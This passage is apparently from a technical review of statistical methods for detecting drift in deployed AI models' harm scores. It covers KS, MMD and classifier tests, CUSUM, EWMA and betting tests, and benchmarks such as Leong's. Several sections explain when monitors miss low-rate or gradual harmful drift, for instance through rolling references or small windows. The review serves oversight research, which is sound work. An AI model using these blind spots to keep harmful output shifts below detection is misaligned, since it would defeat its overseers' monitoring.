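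The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance over which similarity fades. Most users set it to the median distance between all pairs of points. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), this works poorly when the distributions differ on a much smaller or larger scale than that distance. In a simulation in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), a version of the test that allows a specified amount of difference had 33% power with the median bandwidth, 90% at 0.3 times the median, and 4% at twice the median. In other settings the median does little harm, and *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) found it broadly competitive with the best fixed bandwidth.

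### A classifier that tells old data from new

An operator can also train a model to tell the two periods apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every old item 0 and every new item 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
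5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is too far above 50% to be luck.

If the two periods have the same distribution, accuracy on $n$ test items is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 100 test items, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so a one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when accuracy exceeds about 58%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on machine-learning papers about different topics, with 138 to 394 test items per comparison. For all five pairs of topics, it detected the difference in essentially every trial, while MMD's detection rate ranged from 88% to 100%. When both samples came from the same topic, the test raised a false alarm 0.2% of the time.

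The classifier learns which features matter, and the items it most confidently labels as new show the operator where the difference lies. This method needs more data, because the items used for training can't also be used for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that the test loses some power because accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong.

### How a low mixing rate dilutes the signal

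At a mixing rate of $\varepsilon$, current scores follow $(1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon F_1$, where $F_0$ is the reference distribution and $F_1$ the worse one. The gap from the reference is

$$D = \max_x \left|(1-\varepsilon)F_0(x) + \varepsilon F_1(x) - F_0(x)\right| = \varepsilon \max_x \left|F_1(x) - F_0(x)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Even with a perfect classifier, the KS gap can't exceed the mixing rate $\varepsilon$. It reaches $\varepsilon$ only if every bad output scores above every ordinary one.

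With two windows of 100 scores, the alarm limit is $1.358\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.19. A mixing rate below about 19% therefore sets off the alarm only if chance widens the gap between the windows. By a rough calculation, the test detects a 19% rate about 70% of the time, a 15% rate a little less than half the time, and a 10% rate about one time in six. At 4%, it raises an alarm hardly more often than if nothing had changed.

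For the limit to fall to $\varepsilon$, each window needs $2(1.358/\varepsilon)^2$ scores.

| Mixing rate | Scores needed in each window |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92 |
| 10% | 369 |
| 4% | 2,305 |
| 1% | 36,900 |
| 0.61% | 99,000 |

The last row is the rise in misaligned answers that Dickson measured after fine-tuning on insecure code. All these figures assume perfect separation, where the largest gap between $F_1$ and $F_0$ is 1. If the largest gap is 0.5, each window needs four times as many scores. Using a very large reference window reduces the number of current scores needed by at most half.

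Kaplan reviews earlier studies that compared versions of deployed models and finds that none of them states the smallest change it could have found.

Dilution also weakens the other tests. MMD compares average positions in the space the kernel defines. The bad outputs shift that average by a distance proportional to the mixing rate $\varepsilon$, so the squared discrepancy is $\varepsilon^2$ times its value for a complete change. The noise in the squared discrepancy shrinks as $1/n$, so detecting a mixing rate of 10% takes roughly 100 times as many items as detecting a complete change.

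A classifier that tells old outputs from new ones can reach an accuracy of at most $0.5 + \varepsilon/2$, because it can only guess on the unchanged outputs. At a mixing rate of $\varepsilon = 4\%$, that is 52%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula then gives about 3,900 test items for an 80% chance of detection, in addition to the training items.

Much of the need for large windows comes from testing for any kind of change. Suppose an operator knows that only 0.1% of ordinary outputs score between 0.3 and 0.5, and sets an alarm to sound when two or more outputs in a window of 100 score in that range. The alarm would sound falsely in about 0.5% of windows. If 4% of outputs then started to score in that range, it would sound in 91% of windows. The KS test needs windows more than 20 times as large to detect this change because it applies the same limit across the whole distribution, including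 the middle, where chance variation is greatest. But counting works only if the operator has picked the right range and ordinary outputs rarely score there.

### Leong's benchmark of 800 runs

The largest test of KS monitoring on safety classifiers is Leong's. It covers four of them. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each run fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five changed sets:

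- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- long texts with a harmful passage somewhere inside
- real jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with a machine-optimized suffix

With 20 random seeds and window sizes of 100 and 200, this made 800 runs. The first 100 or 200 scores served as a fixed reference, and a sliding window of the same size moved along the stream one score at a time.

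A sliding window involves hundreds of overlapping tests, so the ordinary 5% limit would give far too many false alarms. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 unchanged streams, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. In one later test on DeBERTa, this limit was 0.292 when the window and the reference each held 100 scores, compared with 0.19 for a single test. Increasing the reference to 500 scores lowered the limit to 0.187.

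A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream with no change. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. The monitor raised an alarm on every changed stream. In the 106 failures, it raised an alarm before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both.

The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. False alarm rates per unchanged stream of 500 prompts ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Leong also used those 500 prompts in setting the limits, so the false alarm rates are not an independent check of the limits.

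The delay depended on the pairing of classifier and change. The table shows the mean number of prompts before the alarm, over both window sizes:

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

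The optimized suffixes took longest to detect with DeBERTa but were among the quickest to detect with the two large classifiers, which were slow on paraphrases. An operator can't assume that a monitor tuned on one classifier will be as fast with another. It's unclear how much this crossover matters overall, because it accounts for 18.6% of the variation in delay among successful runs but only 2% to 3% when Leong assigns the failed runs an arbitrary long delay.

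The benchmark is an easy case for sub-threshold drift because the prompts changed all at once and completely, from harmless to mostly harmful. With a window of 100 prompts, a delay of 40 means about 40% of the window was already new when the alarm came. Lower mixing rates are much harder to detect, as the dilution formula predicts. When Leong mixed in only 30% changed prompts, KS detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the 0.292 limit, and in all 10 with the larger reference and its limit of 0.187. In a separate simulation of constant contamination, KS needed a mixing rate of 20% to reach 80% detection.

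Leong also stresses that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of lost accuracy. The classifiers may have judged the harmful prompts correctly, in which case the alarm shows only that users were asking for different things. Because the classifiers scored prompts, the result doesn't directly measure how well KS detects drift in a model's answers.

Setting the limit from unchanged data works only if those data resemble the live test in sample size as well as content. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor that compares embeddings of AI agents' reasoning with an approved baseline. When they set the limit by comparing two halves of the baseline, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, because the limit reflected the wrong sample size. The problem disappeared when the calibration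 matched the live test exactly.

### Singh's 30 quiet days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested all four methods on 14 columns of tabular data from about 30,000 census records. Each method first compared a random daily batch with the reference for 30 simulated days without drift. Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data over 10 days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

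| Method | Quiet days with an alarm, out of 30 (batch of 50) | Quiet days with an alarm, out of 30 (batch of 200) | Drift days detected, 5 years | Drift days detected, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The stability index raised an alarm every day at a batch size of 50 and on 29 of 30 days at 100. Singh used 10 bins and a limit of 0.2, so chance alone brought the average index close to the limit at a batch size of 50. If any of the 14 columns could set off the alarm, theory predicts false alarms nearly every day at 50 but on only about 7 of the 30 days at 100. Rare categories that happened to be missing from a batch may explain the other alarms at 100, since an empty bin adds a large term to the index. An operator who tracks a single harm score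 should get fewer false alarms, on roughly 35% of days at a batch size of 50 and 2% at 100.

The old-or-new classifier raised an alarm when its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random new record above a random old one, reached 0.6. This fixed limit works poorly when the mixing rate is low. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the new records is perfectly recognizable and the rest are unchanged, the ROC-AUC is $0.5 + \varepsilon/2$. It therefore reaches 0.6 only at a mixing rate of 20%, and a larger sample doesn't lower that rate.

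KS did best in this comparison, but its false alarm rate is suspiciously low. A 5% test should give an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 quiet days, but KS and MMD each averaged about 0.2 across all batch sizes. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many, reduced false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it. Both versions may already have included the correction, in which case uncorrected 5% tests would have given more false alarms and more detections.

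### Why MMD succeeded in one study and failed in the other

Leong tested MMD on the classifiers' embeddings for three of the five changes, and it detected all 120 changed streams. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 unchanged windows, 3 of them with Llama Guard. In Singh's study, MMD detected no change, even when ages had risen by 20 years.

Leong's test gave MMD the strongest possible signal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in many dimensions of an embedding at once. Each window also began exactly at the change, so all 100 of its prompts came after the change and no earlier prompts diluted the signal. The delay was therefore 100 prompts in every run and can't be compared with the KS delays.

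Singh changed one of 14 columns, and the listed preprocessing steps don't include putting the columns on a common scale. One column is a census weight, with values mostly in the hundreds of thousands. If Singh left it unscaled, it would dominate the distances between records, and a bandwidth near the typical distance would be around 100,000. Adding 20 years to one person's age would then change the kernel value by about two parts in 100 million. On a common scale, 20 years would be a large shift, about one and a half standard deviations of age. The KS test compares each column separately, so differences in scale between columns don't affect it.

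Embeddings don't usually have one dimension that large, so Singh's failure is probably weak evidence about how MMD performs on text. Leong's perfect score doesn't show that MMD can find sub-threshold drift, because neither study tested it on a mixture. At a mixing rate of 4%, the squared discrepancy would be 1/625 of its value for a complete change.

### Different is not the same as more harmful

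All four statistics are symmetric. Swapping the old and new data would leave $D$, the stability index and MMD unchanged, and a classifier would separate the two periods equally well. A model that had become safer would therefore trigger the same alarm as one that had become more dangerous. For harm scores, a one-sided KS test can check only for a shift toward higher values. Embeddings have no built-in order from less to more harmful, so someone would have to define a direction before testing for a shift along it.

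Harmless changes can also be large. The classifier test on research papers needed only a change of topic to detect a difference, and users change topics all the time. In Leong's set of long texts, the software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each text to the classifiers, so for 200 of the 300 texts the classifiers received only harmless material. The KS monitor still detected a change in 78% to 95% of runs, depending on the classifier, but the difference it detected was mostly not the one that made the texts harmful.

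After an alarm, the operator has to find out what changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old items from new ones, then having someone correctly label the items it most confidently classifies as new. This is more efficient than reading a random sample, in which 96 of 100 outputs would be ordinary at a mixing rate of 4%.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to put the change into words. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the old and new versions and proposes a difference between them, such as a habit that only the new version has. A blind test on other answers then checks whether that description distinguishes the two versions. A confirmed description identifies what is different, but a person or a separate harm measure is still needed to determine whether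 it is worse.

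## Adding up small changes over time

A two-sample test treats each window of outputs separately, so evidence from one window doesn't carry over to the next. If 4% of outputs turn harmful, a KS test on windows of 100 will usually miss the change. Trend monitoring keeps a running total across windows, so a change too small to detect in any single window can still trigger an alarm as evidence accumulates.

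### The cumulative sum

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose the reference scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The monitor expresses each new score $x_t$ as a number of standard deviations above the reference mean, $z_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$, and updates a total that starts at zero:

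$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

The method raises an alarm when the running total $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ from every score makes the total tend to fall while nothing has changed. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative. Otherwise, a long quiet period could push it far below zero, and a later rise would take longer to set off an alarm.

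The ten values below come from a simulation in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control. From the sixth value on, the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. The settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Output | $z_t$ | $z_t - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0 |
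| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.20 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.77 (alarm) |

The highest score is the second, which comes before the change, but the next two outputs cancel its effect on the total. After the change, every score exceeds the allowance but stays below 2 standard deviations, and the total passes 5 on the fifth output after the change. Flagging only single scores above 3 standard deviations would have caught none of these outputs.

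The total also gives a rough estimate of when the change began and how large it is. The total was last zero on the fifth output, so the estimated start is the sixth. The five outputs since then added 5.77 beyond the allowance, so the estimated rise is $0.5 + 5.77/5 = 1.65$ standard deviations. This is more than the true rise of 1.3, partly because alarms tend to occur when scores happen to be high.

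### Why the recursion has this form

Let $f_0$ be the density of scores before the change and $f_1$ the density afterward. The log-likelihood ratio, $\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}$, measures how strongly one score favors "changed" over "unchanged". If scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and the mean goes from 0 to $\delta$, the ratio is

$$\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \delta z - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

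Apart from the constant factor $\delta$, this is $z - k$ with $k = \delta/2$. So the CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, and $k = 0.5$ tunes it to a rise of one standard deviation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice of $k$ detects the targeted shift with the shortest delay among charts with the same average time between false alarms. A smaller $k$ is better for small shifts but makes the chart slower to detect large ones.

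In the example, the final total of 5.77 means that the last five scores are about $e^{5.77} \approx 320$ times as likely under a rise of one standard deviation as under no change.

The CUSUM restarts at zero because nobody knows when the change will begin. A sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the evidence is strong enough for one of two hypotheses. Page interpreted the CUSUM as a series of such tests, according to *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023). Each time a test ends in favor of "unchanged", a new one starts with the next output.

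The same derivation gives a different rule for a low mixing rate. If a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs comes from the worse distribution, the amount to add for a score $x$ is

$$\log\left(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right).$$

In the earlier example, only 0.1% of ordinary outputs score between 0.3 and 0.5. If all bad outputs land in that range and $\varepsilon = 4\%$, an output in the range adds about 3.7 to the total and any other output subtracts 0.04. An alarm limit of $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ guarantees an average of at least 10,000 outputs between false alarms. With that limit, the alarm usually sounds on the third or fourth bad output. As with the simple count, the operator has to know in advance where bad outputs will score.

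### Moving averages and slopes

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also carries evidence forward, but it gradually forgets old scores:

$$E_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, each score counts 80% as much as the one after it. When nothing has changed, the standard deviation of $E_t$ soon settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, or one third for $\lambda = 0.2$. The alarm sounds when $E_t$ is more than $L$ of these standard deviations from zero. The chapter uses $L = 2.938$, which puts the limit at 0.98. On the ten outputs above, $E_t$ reaches 0.83 at the seventh and 1.03 at the eighth, so the alarm sounds two outputs before the CUSUM's. This lead is due to chance, since the two methods are about equally fast on average.

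A smaller $\lambda$ gives older outputs more weight, which makes the EWMA better suited to detecting smaller, longer-lasting changes. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the EWMA is as steady as a plain average of 39 outputs.

A third option is to fit a straight line to the last $n$ scores and test whether it rises. For independent scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the slope is about

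$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n^3}}.$$

A one-sided 5% test then has 80% power against a slope of $8.6/n^{1.5}$ standard deviations per output. Detecting a slope of 0.001 with that power takes about 420 outputs, by which time the mean has risen by 0.42 standard deviations. Comparing the average score with an exactly known reference mean would take about 290. The slope test needs more outputs because it has to estimate the starting level from the same scores, but this also means it works when the operator has no trustworthy starting level. It is a poor choice for detecting a step change that is already over, because scores no longer rise after the step.

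Correlated scores are a particular problem for slopes because they tend to produce runs of high scores, and a run late in the window looks like a trend. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 17% of the time.

### Delay against false alarms

The table shows the average number of outputs before an alarm, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. A three-sigma chart alarms when a single score lies more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. All three charts can alarm on changes in either direction.

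| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.2$, $L=2.938$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, with fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is most like a pass-or-block filter because it checks each output separately. It is faster only for jumps of about 3 standard deviations or more, so operators often run both charts together.

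A monitor for harm needs only the upward total, and dropping the downward one doubles the average run length to about 930 outputs. A busy service would still get many false alarms at that rate. The filter in the first section, with its threshold at 4 standard deviations, gave one false alarm in about 31,600 outputs. Under a standard approximation, a one-sided CUSUM matches this with $h$ at about 8.5 and then detects a rise of one standard deviation in about 17 outputs. The filter took 741 outputs, and batches of 16 took 21. So most of the gain over a filter comes from using graded scores, and accumulating them one by one improves slightly on well-chosen batches.

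Starting the total at $h/2$ instead of zero makes a CUSUM more sensitive for its first few outputs. With $h = 5$, this head start cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 outputs to 6.4 if the shift is present from the start. The head start shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 outputs to 430. An operator could use the head start just after a model update, when a shift is most likely.

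The same arithmetic applies if each observation is a whole check on a fixed set of questions. A drift of one standard error is about a third of the minimum detectable drift of a single check, and one two-sided 5% test would detect it only 17% of the time. A CUSUM over weekly checks would detect the same drift in about ten weeks on average, with a false alarm about once in nine years. These figures assume that the reference is much more precise than each check, because an error in the reference shifts every comparison in the same direction.

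These run lengths assume independent, normally distributed scores. Knoth's (2024) R package *Statistical Process Control* calculates them for other settings and for a mean that drifts steadily. Raw harm scores have a long upper tail, so an operator should set $h$ by running the monitor on unchanged traffic rather than copying it from a table.

### The floor on delay

No detector can be both arbitrarily fast and free of false alarms. Lorden put this on a formal footing in 1971, in what *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first minimax theory of change detection. The approach is to require an average of at least $\gamma$ observations between false alarms and then make the worst-case expected delay as short as possible. When $\gamma$ is large, that delay is at least about

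$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. Each new output supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect $\ln\gamma$ units before it can afford an alarm.

For a normal distribution whose mean rises by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms rarer has a much smaller effect, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$. Making them ten times rarer adds $2\ln 10$, or about 4.6, outputs to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 460 for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

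In the example with a 4% mixing rate, $D$ is about 0.11, and the floor at one false alarm per 10,000 outputs is about 80 outputs. The KS test needed windows of 2,305 to lower its alarm limit to the same mixing rate.

The formula is only a leading term, so it isn't a strict minimum at ordinary false alarm rates. With 930 outputs between false alarms and a shift of one standard deviation, it gives a delay of 13.7 outputs, but the CUSUM in the table takes 10.4. Moustakides proved the exact result in 1986, that no detector with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. This holds only if the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of single known distributions "extremely oversimplified". An operator who monitors harm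 may have a good sample of scores from before the change, but rarely knows what the scores will look like after it.

### Leong's simulation at low mixing rates

Leong compared these methods with a KS monitor on the kind of drift that windows handle worst, a constant low share of bad items. The simulation mixed changed scores into streams of 5,000 at eight rates from 4% to 30%, with 20 streams per rate. The table gives the lowest rate each method detected in at least 80% of streams, along with its delays. Delays are in steps, the number of scores since the change began.

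| Method | Lowest rate detected | Delay at that rate | Delay at a 12% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM, $k=0.5$ | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA, $\lambda=0.05$ | 4% | 917 | 97 |

When 12% of items were changed, the CUSUM alarmed in every stream, after an average of 88 steps and about 11 changed items. KS alarmed in only 55% of streams, after about 170 changed items. The 4% in the table is the lowest rate Leong tested, so the two accumulating methods might detect even lower rates.

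The CUSUM's delay grew about 10.6-fold when the rate fell from 12% to 4%. This is roughly consistent with the floor formula, which predicts a ninefold increase if the mean shift is a third as large.

The simulation was an easy test. Leong drew the changed scores from a normal distribution, cut off at the ends of the scale and fitted to one classifier's scores on paraphrased harmful prompts, instead of using the measured scores. Real scores could be more clustered or overlap more with ordinary ones. Every detector also started when the change did, so there was no earlier traffic in which a false alarm could occur. This timing doesn't help a CUSUM detect the change sooner, because it starts at zero, its lowest possible value.

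The false alarm rates were also unequal. Leong aimed for false alarms in 5% of unchanged streams and got 8% for KS, 6% for the CUSUM and 4% for the EWMA. KS had the most false alarms and still detected the least, so this difference doesn't explain the result. The window size probably explains more of it. KS could detect lower rates with much longer windows, but it would then react more slowly to large changes.

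A more serious doubt is whether the CUSUM works on mixed traffic. Leong ran the monitors on harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing. In one run, the CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to nearly 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results and doesn't claim that the CUSUM is robust. The CUSUM is sensitive to any lasting difference between the reference and normal traffic, so a reference drawn from the wrong mix of prompts could have caused the near-100% rate.

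### Hallucination onset: far from the floor

How close real detectors get to the floor depends on how well the score separates good outputs from bad. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured this for a different change, the point in an answer where a language model starts to make things up. Itkin used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people marked the hallucinated passages. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the probability the model gave it.

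At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Itkin estimates the floor at $\ln 100/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, thresholded | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

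(A recurrent network reads tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.) The delays in the table make the detectors look faster than they were, because each covers only the onsets that the detector caught. The CUSUM version was the fastest but caught the fewest onsets. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay to the end of the answer, the average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens. The allowed false alarm rate was also high. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is roughly one per answer.

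The largest part of the gap comes from the network's single score, which captures only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token in the 33 measurements. This loss alone raises the expected delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two, from 5.9 to 11.5, is harder to predict. The simple formula ignores the strong correlation between the scores of neighboring tokens, but the standard correction for it overshoots, giving about 126 tokens. According to Itkin, the correction applies to long runs, while these alarms come within about 11 tokens, before the correlation has died away.

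Temperature scaling can't help, because it scales the good and bad scores equally. A more flexible recalibration recovered only 12% more evidence. Itkin also tried a textbook CUSUM that assumed each measurement was normally distributed. Its delay was about 41 tokens, longer than the simple linear score's, because adding up badly wrong likelihood ratios mostly accumulates noise.

Accumulation helped, but less than a better score did. Switching from the linear to the nonlinear score saved 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear score saved another 4.5. For a harm monitor, this suggests improving the classifier or judge before tuning $k$ and $h$.

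The comparison with drift is imperfect because hallucinations are brief. The marked passages averaged about 11 tokens, so many ended before a detector could have reacted. Sub-threshold drift persists by definition, so a monitor that misses it in the first hundred outputs can still detect it later.

### Fixed and rolling references

Every score in a CUSUM depends on the reference mean, so small errors in that mean matter. An average of 100 reference outputs has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. If the average is too low by that amount, the one-sided CUSUM with $h = 5$ gives a false alarm about every 415 outputs instead of every 930. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a correction that widens the limits to allow for such errors. In its example with 100 reference values, $L$ for the EWMA rises from 2.938 to 3.384, which gives 90% confidence that the average run length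 is at least the intended 465.

The reference must also come from before the drift. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models long bookkeeping tasks in which accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within the first 20 turns. A CUSUM that uses the first 30 turns as its reference, as one of Şenol's did, would include most of such a collapse in that reference.

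A harder choice is whether to keep the reference fixed or move it with the data. A rolling reference compares current scores with those of, say, 200 outputs ago. If the mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per output, the measured gap stays at 0.2 standard deviations. An alarm set at a gap of 0.5 would never sound, even though the total drift reaches 5 standard deviations after 5,000 outputs.

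A CUSUM with a rolling reference can eventually detect gradual drift. By a rough calculation with $h = 8.5$, a constant gap of 0.2 between the scores and the reference triggers an alarm after about 1,800 outputs on average. But the alarm would indicate a gap of only 0.2 when the scores had moved by 1.8. With a fixed reference, the same CUSUM would alarm after roughly 500 outputs, at a total drift of about 0.5.

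*MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes rolling checks used at the retailer Target. A language model rates product recommendations and search results from 1 to 10 every four hours. One check compares the latest run with the past 7 days to catch sudden failures. A second compares the past 7 days with the past 30 to catch gradual decline, and triggers a warning if the mean rating has dropped by 1 point or the share of bad ratings has risen by 10 percentage points.

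The midpoints of those two periods are only 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline of 0.08 points a day would produce a gap of 0.92 and never trigger the rating check, though it adds up to 2.4 points a month. The other check would likewise miss a steady rise of 24 percentage points a month. The team also recommends periodically rescoring a fixed calibration set, but that is meant to catch changes in the judge. The warning limits are the operators' initial guesses, and Nesen and colleagues haven't yet measured delays or false alarms.

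*HoloAegis* (2026) applies the same idea within a conversation by comparing fast and slow moving averages of its embeddings. Under a steady drift, an EWMA trails the current value by $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ observations, so the gap between the two averages settles at a constant level no matter how far the conversation has moved.

A fixed reference doesn't absorb drift in this way. In one of Leong's tests, the KS monitor with a fixed reference took 94 prompts on average to detect a change spread over 50 prompts. When the change was spread over 200 prompts, the delay rose to 210, and the monitor still detected it in 9 of 10 streams.

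However, a fixed reference goes out of date as users take up new topics and companies add features. A harmless rise of 0.5 standard deviations would set off the CUSUM with $h = 5$ about every 38 outputs until someone replaced the reference. Leong therefore recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, but doesn't test how it handles gradual harmless change. Xie cites work by Helm and colleagues on groups of AI agents, where fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents themselves learn and change.

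An operator can run one monitor with a fixed reference and another with a rolling reference. If both raise an alarm, something has probably changed recently and quickly. If only the fixed-reference monitor does, the cause is either slow drift or an older change that the rolling reference has already absorbed. Using the same prompts at every check keeps the fixed reference usable for longer.

When the fixed monitor raises an alarm, someone has to read a sample of outputs before accepting a new reference. Automatic resets would turn the fixed reference into a slow rolling one. Even with careful review, small accepted rises can add up: ten rises of 0.3 standard deviations total 3 standard deviations. The operator should keep the original reference outputs, rescore them with the current classifier, and record the total distance from them at every reset.

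## Checking continuously without piling up false alarms

Each time an operator checks an unchanged model, there is another chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

If weekly checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Checks that reuse all the earlier data overlap, so their errors tend to coincide, but an ordinary 5% test of the mean still gives at least one false alarm about 25% of the time over 20 checks.

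An operator who knows the number of checks in advance can divide the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among them, giving 0.25% to each of 20 checks. A monitor on a live service has no planned last check, so its operator can't divide the 5% this way. A CUSUM with a fixed limit will eventually give a false alarm, and the limit controls only how long that takes on average. Betting tests give a stronger guarantee because they limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

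### A bet against "no change"

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that harm scores have risen. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and their reference mean is $\mu_0$. After an output with score $x_t$, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(x_t - \mu_0)\bigr).$$

The gambler has to choose the size of the bet, $\lambda$, before seeing the score. It can't exceed $1/\mu_0$, or a score of zero would leave the gambler in debt. As long as the expected score is $\mu_0$ regardless of earlier scores, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, so no way of choosing $\lambda$ makes money on average.

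The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 5\%$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that this ever happens without a change:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the average wealth at the end can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 1. The inequality also covers games that lose money on average, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

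In this invented run, the reference mean is 0.10 and $\lambda = 5$, so each score $x$ multiplies wealth by $0.5 + 5x$. The scores rise from the fourth output on.

| Output | Score | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 2.38 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 5.35 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 1.40 | 7.48 |
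| 8 | 0.28 | 1.90 | 14.2 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 24.9 (alarm) |

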